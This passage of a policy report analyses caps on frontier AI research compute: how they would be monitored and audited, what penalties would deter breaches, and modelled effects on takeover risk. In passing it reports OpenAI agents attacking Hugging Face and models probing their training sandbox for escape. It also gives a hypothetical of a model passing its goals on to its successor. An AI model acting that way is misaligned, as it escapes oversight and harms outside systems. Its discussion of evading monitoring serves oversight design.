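| Usable now | Cloud records; job classification on cooperative clouds; rough power monitoring; trade data on chips | Site inspections | Suspending cloud customers; export controls; licences based on reports; controls on chipmaking equipment |
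| Near-term | Job classification that resists evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; chip location by software; chip register | Chips that prove what software they are running, using existing security features | Network limits outside the chip; full control of chip production |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip; tamper-resistant location checks | Protected computing areas on AI chips; proof of how a model was trained; sealed monitoring processors; tamper-resistant proof of a chip's software | Built-in off-switches; remote disabling; licences enforced by the chip |
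| Speculative | None | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Network limits built into the chip |

"Usable now" is a generous label because it includes working prototypes, and it doesn't mean any regulator uses the mechanism. Ansari also considers remote disabling politically speculative, because few countries would let a foreign government switch off their chips.

Ansari's main conclusion is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. A cap on a domestic company is easier to enforce than a treaty. The regulator can send inspectors without asking another government, and it can subpoena the cloud providers. The regulator also faces a weaker opponent. Ansari separates commercial companies from well-funded criminal groups and from states, and thinks current security techniques could in principle handle most of what a commercial company would try.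 The protection only has to make cheating cost more than complying. However, a frontier developer with thousands of excellent engineers might be harder to stop than a typical commercial company.

Hardware also can't detect everything, even with better engineering. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari compares the 20 hardware mechanisms with 20 controls on running models and finds that 12 of the controls have a direct or near-direct hardware counterpart. Counting how much a model reasons before it answers has no such counterpart, because "reasoning" is a property of the software.

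### Data centres that nobody has declared

A company might also use a site that appears in no register or cloud contract. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements to find where enforcement would fail first. It divides the problem into three parts: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from leaving the monitored system, and finding chips that are already outside it.

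They expect the first two to remain possible even if the rules cover quite small amounts of compute. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site as a last resort. New chips are easy to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

Finding hidden chips gets much harder as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but they can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

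The forum post *Is a pause enforceable?* concludes that a pause looks enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

A hidden site matters less under a company cap than under a total ban. Ten thousand chips would add only about 3 percent to Alder's research allowance, and they would need about 900 days to repeat the training run that took 100,000 H100s 90 days. But if algorithms became ten times more efficient in a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the same chips could then train an equally capable model in 90 days. Hidden sites could keep doing more damage even though inspectors would be no better at finding them.

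### The monitoring plan of a proposed treaty

The most detailed plan for combining these checks comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which makes it far stricter than any cap discussed here. A regulator could still use much of its monitoring system.

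Within 120 days, each country would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site. It would register the chips' serial numbers, locations and connections, and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could remove chips from the register by reporting them as scrap.

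Inspectors, sealed cameras and power meters would monitor the declared sites continuously. Operators would declare what their chips were running, and inspectors would rerun some of those jobs to check that the results matched. If inspectors couldn't be sure what a group of chips was running, those chips would have to be switched off. This reverses the usual burden of proof and would give companies a strong reason to make their work easy to check.

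The plan also relies heavily on people. The United States and China would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, any contract meant to silence them would be void, and they and their families could claim asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track.

Countries could request surprise inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections per country each year. Both the United States and China would have to approve each inspection. Read literally, this rule would let either country veto an inspection of itself. A domestic regulator wouldn't need a suspected firm's consent to inspect it.

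Scher and colleagues admit that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking that an existing model isn't doing dangerous research. Their treaty mostly avoids the second problem by stopping AI development early, but a cap on research compute can't, because today's models already do research.

### How many jobs to check

Auditors can't read every job, but they don't have to. If a share f of the jobs is in breach and an auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is

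1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of jobs are in breach, each check has a 1 − f chance of landing on a compliant job, and the chance that all n checks do is (1 − f)^n. When 1 percent of jobs are in breach, 300 checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one. The total number of jobs hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than 300.

The formula assumes that:

- the list of jobs is complete
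- the auditor chooses at random, and the company can't predict the choice or alter the records afterwards
- an auditor who looks at a breach always recognises it.

If auditors recognised only half of the breaches they looked at, 300 checks would have a 78 percent chance of finding one, and getting back to 95 percent would take about 600. Extra checks can't find jobs that are missing from the list, such as any run on Alder's 40,000 undeclared chips.

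To enforce a cap on compute, auditors should also sample chip-hours rather than jobs. Suppose Alder's 60,000 mislabelled chips spent the whole quarter on one huge job, on a list of 100,000 jobs. Checking 300 random jobs would give only a 0.3 percent chance of finding it. But those chips account for about 8 percent of all the chip-hours that Alder lists as customer service. An auditor who picked random chips at random hours from that category, and asked what each was doing, would need only 35 checks for a 95 percent chance.

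The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much whistleblowers add to the chance of detection. If 40 people know about a breach and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 55 percent. With five people it is under 10 percent. Employees talk to each other and share loyalties, so their decisions aren't independent, but a breach is still harder to keep secret when more people know about it.

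### How big a penalty has to be

A company that cares only about money will comply if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

If Alder expects to gain $2 billion from its extra research and has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $4 billion to deter a breach. At a 10 percent chance it must exceed $20 billion, and at 95 percent about $2.1 billion is enough. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, applies this condition to monitoring AI compute. It borrows from cryptography the idea of a "covert adversary", someone who will cheat only if they can probably stay hidden. Imperfect monitoring can still be useful against such an opponent.

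This calculation assumes that Alder keeps the $2 billion even if it gets caught. If inspectors catch the breach early enough to stop the research and take away the benefit, Alder gains $2 billion half the time and pays the penalty the other half. Any penalty above $2 billion then deters it, which is half the penalty needed when Alder keeps the benefit.

The $2 billion is the least reliable number here, because the regulator can't see how much a company expects to gain from a lead. Some companies couldn't pay a fine this large, which a later section covers.

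### Why detection has to get faster

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause agreed between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. There are no fines. A country caught cheating loses the benefits of the agreement, because its rival starts racing again. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating undetected is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile at the detection probability p where

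3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p = 2.5

which gives p = 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent. That is surprisingly low, and it follows from how much a country loses when the agreement collapses. At that level, 68 percent of attempts to cheat would still succeed. This is fine if the threat means that nobody tries, but not if a single breach could be catastrophic.

Monitors also have to detect a breach before the country behind catches up with the paused leader. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the later a country starts cheating, the faster it can progress. Catching up would take 12 months of secret work at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. As this time shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive, until it costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that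 point to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. Even in the model, the two countries might race when they could sustain an agreement, because racing is also a stable outcome. But the same time pressure would apply to company caps. If Alder's research is capped while its customer-service fleet keeps growing, it has more chips it could switch to research. The training run that took 100,000 H100s 90 days would take 400,000 less than 23 days, and could finish before a quarterly report was due. The regulator would need more frequent reports as the fleet grew.

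### The fines regulators can impose today

No current law caps a developer's compute, but existing penalties show what legislators have been willing to authorise.

| Law or bill | Size of fine | What it would take to reach $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | 4,000 violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | Turnover of about $133 billion |
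| US export law, civil penalties | Up to twice the value of the transaction, or about $375,000 if that is higher | A $2 billion transaction |
| Senator Warner's bill on government access to models | At least $100,000 a day | About 110 years at the minimum rate |

Only the EU's fine comes close, and only for the largest companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine of 3 percent would be over $12 billion if the Commission counted the whole group's revenue. For a developer with revenue of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion.

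The export-law formula is a better model for penalizing a cap breach because the fine grows with the size of the breach. Alder used 80,000 H100-equivalents more than its cap allowed. At $2.77 an hour each, that much compute costs about $485 million a quarter. A fine of twice that value would be $970 million, still less than a quarter of what deterrence requires, so the multiple would have to be more than eight.

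### Taking away chips, research time or jobs

Losing access to suppliers can hurt a company much more than paying a fine. In 2017 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE agreed to pay the US government about $1.2 billion for illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. It then broke the terms of the settlement, and in April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying it. ZTE stopped its main operations within about a month.

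A similar order would affect AI developers very unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so their cloud providers could suspend them almost immediately. Google owns its chips, so cutting off its supply of new ones would slow its growth but leave its existing chips running. A full suspension would also harm the customers who depend on a developer's models, which might make a regulator hesitate to order one.

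Suspending only the company's research avoids most of that harm. If Alder had to leave its 300,000 research chips idle for three months, it would waste about $1.8 billion in rent and fall behind its rivals. Using the chips to serve customers could recover some of the money but not the lost research time. A research suspension seems the most fitting penalty for a company that broke its cap to get ahead, and the regulator can impose it without knowing what the lead was worth. A regulator could also order the company to delete a model trained in breach, although proving deletion is difficult.

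Personal liability falls on the people who make the decision. Since 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company have had to certify its financial reports, and wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. A cap could require a named executive to certify each compute report in the same way. An executive willing to risk $4 billion of shareholders' money might not risk prison. But prosecutors would have to prove that the executive knew the report was false, which gives executives a reason to avoid finding out whether it is accurate.

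### OpenAI's system for halting jobs

A suspension order is useful only if the company can obey it quickly, and OpenAI has shown that a company can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the controls it introduced after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models test the training environment by continually trying to break out of it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that the system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

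People still make some of these decisions. When monitoring flags suspicious activity, OpenAI expects staff to pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute it covers, so monitoring 300,000 H100-equivalents of inference would take about another 60,000.

OpenAI built the system to contain its models, not to enforce a cap, and the company decides when to use it. A regulator would need the legal power to order a shutdown and a way to check that the chips had stopped and stayed stopped. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would provide part of this by letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. That power would cover a breach of the cap only if exceeding a compute limit counted as one of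 those incidents.

### Whether a regulator would act

The ZTE ban lasted three months. President Trump said publicly that too many jobs were being lost in China. The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July 2018, after ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its board. Although the penalty was severe by most standards, other companies could conclude that a government may back down from a punishment that threatens a large company's survival.

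A frontier AI developer would have even more leverage over its own government, which may use its models for defence and count on its spending for economic growth. The Commerce Department also announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule while it was still legally in effect. If Alder has a 50 percent chance of getting caught and, once caught, only a 50 percent chance of paying the full penalty, the penalty needed to deter it rises from $4 billion to $8 billion. Raising the maximum fine may not help, because officials may be less willing to impose a larger one.

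A version of this problem arises in Gan's model, where the threat to resume racing deters cheating only if the other country would prefer racing to waiting once it discovers the breach. In Gan's example it would, but by a fairly small margin. Koopmanschap and Barten don't address this question because their analysis ends when someone detects a violation.

Staffing could be an obstacle too. If each of 300 job checks took an auditor two days, one company would need about ten full-time auditors for that task alone. This isn't many by the standards of bank supervision, but the auditors would need skills that AI companies pay extremely well for. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission manages to keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

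Legislators could reduce the regulator's discretion by fixing the penalty in advance. In the EU's carbon market, a company that emits more than its permits cover pays €100 for each excess tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still has to hand over the missing permits. Under a similar rule, Alder would pay a set price for each excess chip-hour and lose 80,000 H100-equivalents from its research allowance for the next quarter. Officials would still have to be willing to declare that an important company had broken the cap.

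## What a cap would do to progress, risk and competition

A cap on research compute would probably slow a frontier developer by less than the size of the cut suggests. Whether the slowdown makes a catastrophe less likely depends mainly on how much safety researchers achieve in the extra time, which nobody has measured. A cap that binds only one of the leading companies loses most of its benefit. No government has tried such a cap, so the evidence comes from modeling and from estimates of how US chip restrictions affect Chinese companies.

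### From less compute to slower progress

In a worked example, AI Futures Project supposes that companies at full speed take 18 months to get from Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to top-expert-dominating AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also supposes a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that period.

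Gan turned this example into equations in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. A company's research advances at

pace = productivity of the AI doing the research × (research compute)^0.5

The AI's productivity rises tenfold between the milestones, and the company's total compute doubles every six months. Because the exponent on research compute is about 0.5, halving that compute cuts the pace by only 29 percent. A company that cuts its research share from 50 percent to 25 percent takes 22.1 months instead of 18. It would take 25.5 months if its total compute weren't growing, but the growth shortens the delay because a slowed company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

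The exponent is an assumption, and it should be lower if progress depends mostly on ideas that researchers can test with little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it took to develop each of 36 training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It suggests that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. However, among innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled each year, so a fixed cap would constrain more of them over time.

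### Where the extra time falls

The AI Futures Project also ran its proposals through its forecasting model. It assumed that the minimum compute shares for customers and safety research would start at the Automated Coder milestone, leaving effectively 10 percent of compute for capability research. In the model, most of the delay from the minimums comes at low capability levels, while the nine-month rule slows progress more at high levels.

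Gan's simpler equations show why. The table applies them to both rules, treating the minimums as a 10 percent research share and keeping that share at 50 percent under the nine-month rule. The calculations are illustrative and separate from the AI Futures Project's projections.

| Rule | Months for first half of the capability range | Months for second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 15.1 | 2.9 | 18.0 |
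| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 24.5 | 3.7 | 28.2 |
| Nine-month rule | 19.6 | 6.0 | 25.6 |

Under the minimums, the company starts with a fifth of the research compute it would otherwise have had. It reaches the halfway point nine months late, but by then its fleet is three times as large as it would have been on the original date. Its research compute is then about 60 percent of what the full-speed company had at the halfway point, so the second half takes less than a month longer than it did for the full-speed company.

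The nine-month rule would slow the company's research only a little at first, because the newest model would do research only 1.2 times as fast as the one the company may use. Near the end, the newest model would do research 4.4 times as fast.

The AI Futures Project would prefer the extra time to come late, when haste is most dangerous and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. In Gan's version of the example, three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the second half of the range, where the minimums add little time. Extra time early on still helps if lessons from weaker models also apply to stronger ones.

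The contrast between the two rules is more believable than any specific number of months. The AI Futures Project's full model has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), and changing one of them could move the forecast date for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The forecasts have also shifted. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

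A cap's effects also depend on when it starts. The project's team is confident that aggressive limits would be good from around the arrival of Automated Coder, but its members disagree about starting today. Their median estimates for that arrival fall between 2027 and 2030. Earlier limits would mostly delay Automated Coder itself and would lengthen the dangerous period after it by less. But waiting is risky if the law takes years. One commenter on the AI Futures Project post estimated that it would take four to six years to get from drafting a bill to an enforceable rule, while another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

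### What restrictions on Chinese companies suggest

The closest real case to a cap is the November 2026 US rule on supplying chips to overseas data centres that rent them to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI compute. They make up a third of the compute China can use to train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

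In ChinaTalk's model, each 10 percentage points of this rented compute that the rule blocks delays China's growth in frontier compute by a little over a month, measured at the end of 2028. Blocking 60 percent would delay it by a little over six months.

How much the rule will stop is the largest unknown in the model and explains about half the spread in the results. Chips were already leaking to China before the rule. ChinaTalk cites an analysis suggesting that six leading models from four Chinese labs trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those labs can only rent or smuggle. Megaspeed, a company under criminal investigation in the US, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

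China's models would probably fall behind by less than its compute would, because a follower can copy methods that already work, distil a leader's model or steal its weights. It would still need chips to run the resulting model for millions of users, and the rule also makes those chips harder to get.

A capped company at the frontier would have fewer of these shortcuts. If all the leading companies were capped, none could distil a much stronger model, so their capabilities might slow nearly as much as their effective research compute. The cap would restrain them less if one leading company remained uncapped, because the others could learn from its models.

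ChinaTalk's estimate is a projection for a rule that is a few weeks old, and it measures chips instead of capability. It supports the first step of the argument, that restrictions can leave a company with less compute than it would have had. It is weak evidence of how much the restrictions will slow improvement in the company's models.

### From slower progress to lower risk

Gan's models split the danger in a given month into two parts:

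danger = (danger of using the current model + danger per advance × pace) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Each month the current model is in use carries some risk. Training a stronger one adds risk that depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. Slowing down therefore gives researchers more time to learn before each new model, but it also means more months of risk from existing models.

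The balance depends on how productive safety research is. Gan set this productivity so that a 12-month pause at Automated Coder reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, because 40 percent is the AI Futures Project's guess for a good regulatory regime. On that assumption, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also considers what happens if safety research achieves nothing. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, with 25 percent for safety, lengthens the 18 months to 30. This raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are around for longer. Making researchers use old models, with a lag that causes the same one-year delay, raises it by 16.8 points. In this case, the late slowdown that the AI Futures Project likes about its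 nine-month rule is a drawback, because it adds months when the models are most dangerous.

A 12-month pause at the start does better, lowering the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing. The company keeps adding chips during the pause and then passes through the most dangerous levels faster. Gan notes that this result would weaken if a rapid catch-up were disproportionately dangerous.

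Gan tested ten assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares for customers and safety lowered the chance of catastrophe under all ten, by 15 to 71 points, while the effect of the old-model rule ranged from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall. These results are a good reason to pair any cap on capability research with a minimum for safety research.

Much of the benefit may even be achievable without slowing capability research. In the allocation paper, Gan diverts extra compute from serving customers to safety and uses more of it early. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule that also cut capability research lowered that chance by less than one additional percentage point.

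That comparison assumes that the company starts with half its compute in capability research and that customers can use nearly all of its chips once the research is finished. If research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, or customers can't absorb the freed chips, cutting research is the cheaper way to pay for safety. Gan thinks this is true of one frontier lab, based on its accounts, discussed earlier.

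### One company's restraint and a rule for everyone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition. In its model, three companies each choose how much compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three, but a company that gets ahead is more likely to win a large commercial prize. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies by 2.5 a company's odds of beating that rival to the prize.

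Each company has an incentive to go too fast because it counts only the damage to its own stake, a third of the total, and because it hopes to take the prize from the others. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies put 50 percent of compute into research, which reproduces the 18-month example.

| Companies and rule | Research share | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
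| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Common limit that delays completion by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common limit with no deadline | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four companies racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The 69-month result is close to a halt. It comes from a model in which companies earn nothing from customers along the way and no foreign rival can overtake them. The 12-month limit is more realistic but still leaves almost a 50% chance of catastrophe under these assumptions.

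Capping every leading company reduces risk more than capping one. If one company limits research to 5 percent of its compute, its two rivals cut their share only from 50 to 44 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 65 percent. If all three accept the same limit, the chance falls to 40 percent. A regulator should therefore care more about covering every leading company than about setting each cap at exactly the right level.

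Requiring safety research without limiting capability research also leaves the risk high. In Gan's model, when each company must spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the companies take compute away from customers and put the remaining 75 percent into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent. Gan similarly points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed.

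Much of this reduction depends on the starting risk of 75 percent. Gan also runs the model with 25 percent, the probability of an AI takeover by 2100 that a group of forecasters gave in 2022. A common limit then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69.

### Work that moves to uncapped companies

Most of the world's AI chips would be outside the caps. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that adding the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half. If a cap on total chips made Alder, the hypothetical developer, give up 100,000 rented ones, an uncapped company could rent them, perhaps at a lower price, and Alder's researchers could move to that company.

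A cap on research compute reduces this problem, since Alder can keep the chips and use them to serve customers. The regulator can also extend the scheme to any company that grows past a certain size, but neither measure applies to developers abroad.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months in raw capability. If American companies stopped, it estimates that China would take longer than that to catch up, about a year, because it would have fewer new American models and algorithms to learn from. The Project would have American companies use that year to slow down, and let them speed up again if China came close to overtaking them. It also argues that racing might not protect the lead, because American companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models.

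This reply is persuasive for a short slowdown, but much less so for a cap meant to last five years, unless China adopts something similar. Anthropic, which has a stake because it competes with Chinese developers, has published scenarios in which the United States keeps its lead only by tightening export controls and curbing distillation. A domestic cap would make both measures more important.

### Protection for incumbents

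Caps can protect the companies that already lead. A newcomer with a promising method and few customers couldn't use 70 percent of its compute to serve them, so the minimum would stop it from doing the research it needs to attract more. Exempting companies below a certain size solves this, but researchers and investors could then leave capped companies for exempt ones.

It would be wrong to read Gan's racing model as a case for fewer companies, even though it seems to imply that entrenched incumbents would make everyone safer. In the model, two companies race less than three, and three race less than four.

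Gan gives every added company its own full fleet of chips and leaves out prices, so the model can't show what customers would lose if two companies controlled the market. It also leaves out the political power those two would have over their regulator.

### Benefits that arrive later

Slowing AI also delays whatever good it would do. IFP lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the possible benefits, and says slowing down is not a decision anyone should take lightly.

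Gan estimates part of what would be lost under some very cautious plans. In the strictest, a company spends a year using all its compute for safety research, then resumes development while still using every spare chip for safety. Customers get no services for 30 months, but they lose only 13 percent of the five-year total because services grow so much later on. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a plan with 7.5 months of pure safety research loses 4.1 percent of the five-year total and about half of the first two years' services.

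These percentages measure services to customers. They include neither the harm to patients who die before a cure arrives nor the offsetting value of avoiding a catastrophe. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely could reasonably find even 4 percent too much.

A cap that moves chips from research to customers causes a smaller loss in the short run, since people get more use out of existing models while they wait for better ones. IFP's version would apply only after automated research crossed a set danger level, so it would cause no loss if that never happened.

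### Limiting assessed risk instead

Compute is a poor measure of danger. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each use 50,000 H100-equivalents for capability research. Alder has caught its model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor and keeps using it, while Birch has withdrawn a similar model. A compute cap would treat the two companies alike, even though Alder is taking the greater risk.

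In the long term, the AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the risk itself. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe in the coming period, then combine their estimates in a weighted average. A company might have to keep its estimated risk below 1 percent a month. It could do so by slowing down, monitoring its models better, or choosing a less efficient design that is easier to understand. It could move quickly when that was safe and slow down during the most dangerous stages.

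One percent a month is a very high limit. Three companies that each ran that risk would together have about a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within 17 months. The project itself contrasts this limit with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

Even this limit might be impossible to meet on time. Gan's version allows each company about 1.6 percent a month and a delay of at most a year, so development can take up to 30 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If every chip were used for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months.

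That fits within 30 months only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Below that, no plan can meet both the risk limit and the deadline, and the plan Gan found works only down to 69 percent. If the regulator kept the risk limit and gave up the deadline, the delay would be 25 months at half the assumed productivity and 52 months at a quarter. A fixed research share, by contrast, makes the delay predictable but leaves the remaining risk unknown.

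The estimates are also a matter of opinion. Suppose three assessors put Alder's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 4 percent. With equal weights, the average is about 1.6 percent, so Alder has to slow down. If the government drops the third assessor, the average falls to 0.35 percent and Alder can speed up. No experiment could settle which assessor was right, because the event they are estimating has never happened.

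The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would press assessors for low risk estimates, and that a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked without anyone being able to prove bias. A miscount of chips is easier to expose. Assessors may also not be ready to produce such estimates, since the risk report that METR, an independent evaluator, produced with the companies' cooperation contains no numerical ones.

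For now, a limit on research compute looks like the safer rule to enforce, and published risk assessments could be grounds for tightening or relaxing it. This would let assessors build a track record on smaller incidents, which outsiders could check, before any company's right to operate depended on their risk estimates.

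## How the caps compare with capital-based limits

A chip cap restricts what a company can do with AI, while a limit tied to capital loosens as the company gets richer. Capital rules have the advantage of leaving money to pay for losses and making owners bear more of the cost of the risks they take. Both advantages shrink once the possible damage exceeds what the company owns, so a chip cap is the better main limit on dangerous research. Capital, insurance or bonds are more useful for smaller accidents and unpaid fines.

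### Three bank rules

A bank can lend out its capital like any other money, rather than holding it as cash in a vault. US regulators compare this capital with the bank's assets in several ways.

The risk-weighted capital ratio gives safe assets a low weight and risky ones a high weight:

capital ratio = capital ÷ sum of (value of each asset × its risk weight)

Suppose a bank has $40 billion of US government bonds with a risk weight of 0 percent, $40 billion of home loans at 50 percent and $20 billion of company loans at 100 percent. Its risk-weighted assets come to $40 billion. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum capital requirements* sets a minimum of 6 percent of those assets for Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, so this bank needs $2.4 billion. If it sold the bonds and lent the money to companies, its risk-weighted assets would double to $80 billion and it would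 need $4.8 billion of Tier 1 capital.

The leverage ratio ignores risk:

leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital ÷ average total assets

The minimum leverage ratio is 4 percent, so the same bank needs $4 billion in capital whichever assets it holds. That is more than the risk-weighted rule requires while the bank owns the bonds, and less after it swaps them for loans. The largest banks also face a supplementary leverage ratio, which counts commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet. The Federal Reserve sees the stricter form of that ratio as a backstop to the risk-weighted rules.

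The Volcker Rule, which Congress passed in 2010, generally bars banks from speculating with their own money and from owning hedge funds or private equity funds. Its supporters wanted to keep speculative investing away from banks that taxpayers might have to rescue, as Kao, in *Playing by the Volcker Rule*, recounts. Banks may still keep small stakes in funds they set up, as long as

total paid for fund stakes ≤ 3% × Tier 1 capital

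A bank with $50 billion of Tier 1 capital can therefore invest up to $1.5 billion in covered funds. *Permitted investment in a covered fund*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the bank to meet this limit on the last day of each quarter. The bank must also deduct its stakes from Tier 1 capital when it calculates its capital ratios, so the ratios would not fall even if every fund became worthless.

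The two capital ratios make sure the bank can absorb losses, and they also discourage its owners from taking bad bets. Suppose the bank, with $100 billion of assets, can make a bet that is equally likely to gain $10 billion or lose $12 billion, an average loss of $1 billion. If the bank has only $4 billion of capital, its owners can't lose more than that, and depositors or the government bear the other $8 billion. The owners expect to gain $3 billion, so they take the bet. With $15 billion of capital, they would bear the whole loss and have good reason to refuse. This is one argument for much higher minimums. Miller (2024), in *ChatGPT 4.0 on Simple, Higher Regulatory Capital Requirements*, refers to earlier work with a co-author that found a 15 percent leverage ratio can be viable.

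Neither ratio stops a bank from making more risky loans if it raises more capital. The Volcker limit is closer to a cap because it restricts one activity directly, but it also rises with the bank's capital.

The Volcker limit has stayed at 3 percent, but it now covers less. Regulators excluded venture capital funds and credit funds from the rule in 2020 (Federal Register, 2020). Kao, writing in an undergraduate law review, argues that these exclusions contradict the rule's purpose and expose banks to risky investments that are hard to sell. A bank can also invest directly alongside a fund, buying the same assets, without counting that money towards the limit. A chip cap with a list of exempt uses could lose coverage in the same way.

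### How banks shaded their risk weights

From 2007, international rules let large banks use their own models to set risk weights. A bank estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate meant a lower risk weight and a lower capital requirement.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, had an unusually good way to test whether this affected the estimates. German supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years one bank's loan to a company might fall under the new system while another bank's loan to the same company still had a fixed weight. Both banks estimated the risk of the same event, but only one could lower its capital requirement by reporting a low number.

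Estimates of the same company's default probability in the same year were 22 to 29 percent lower where they determined the bank's required capital. At a typical default probability, that cut the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The data covered 1,603 German banks, of which 45 used their own models and made about half the loans. If those 45 had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the new system, an increase of 76 percent.

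The banks charged these borrowers similar or higher interest rates, which suggests they understood the risk. The underestimates were larger at banks that were short of capital. Yet Behn and colleagues don't allege fraud, and they found no significant change in the estimates when existing loans moved to the new system. The underestimates were worst in loans that banks made after the reform. The incentive seems to have made the models less accurate without anyone having to falsify a number.

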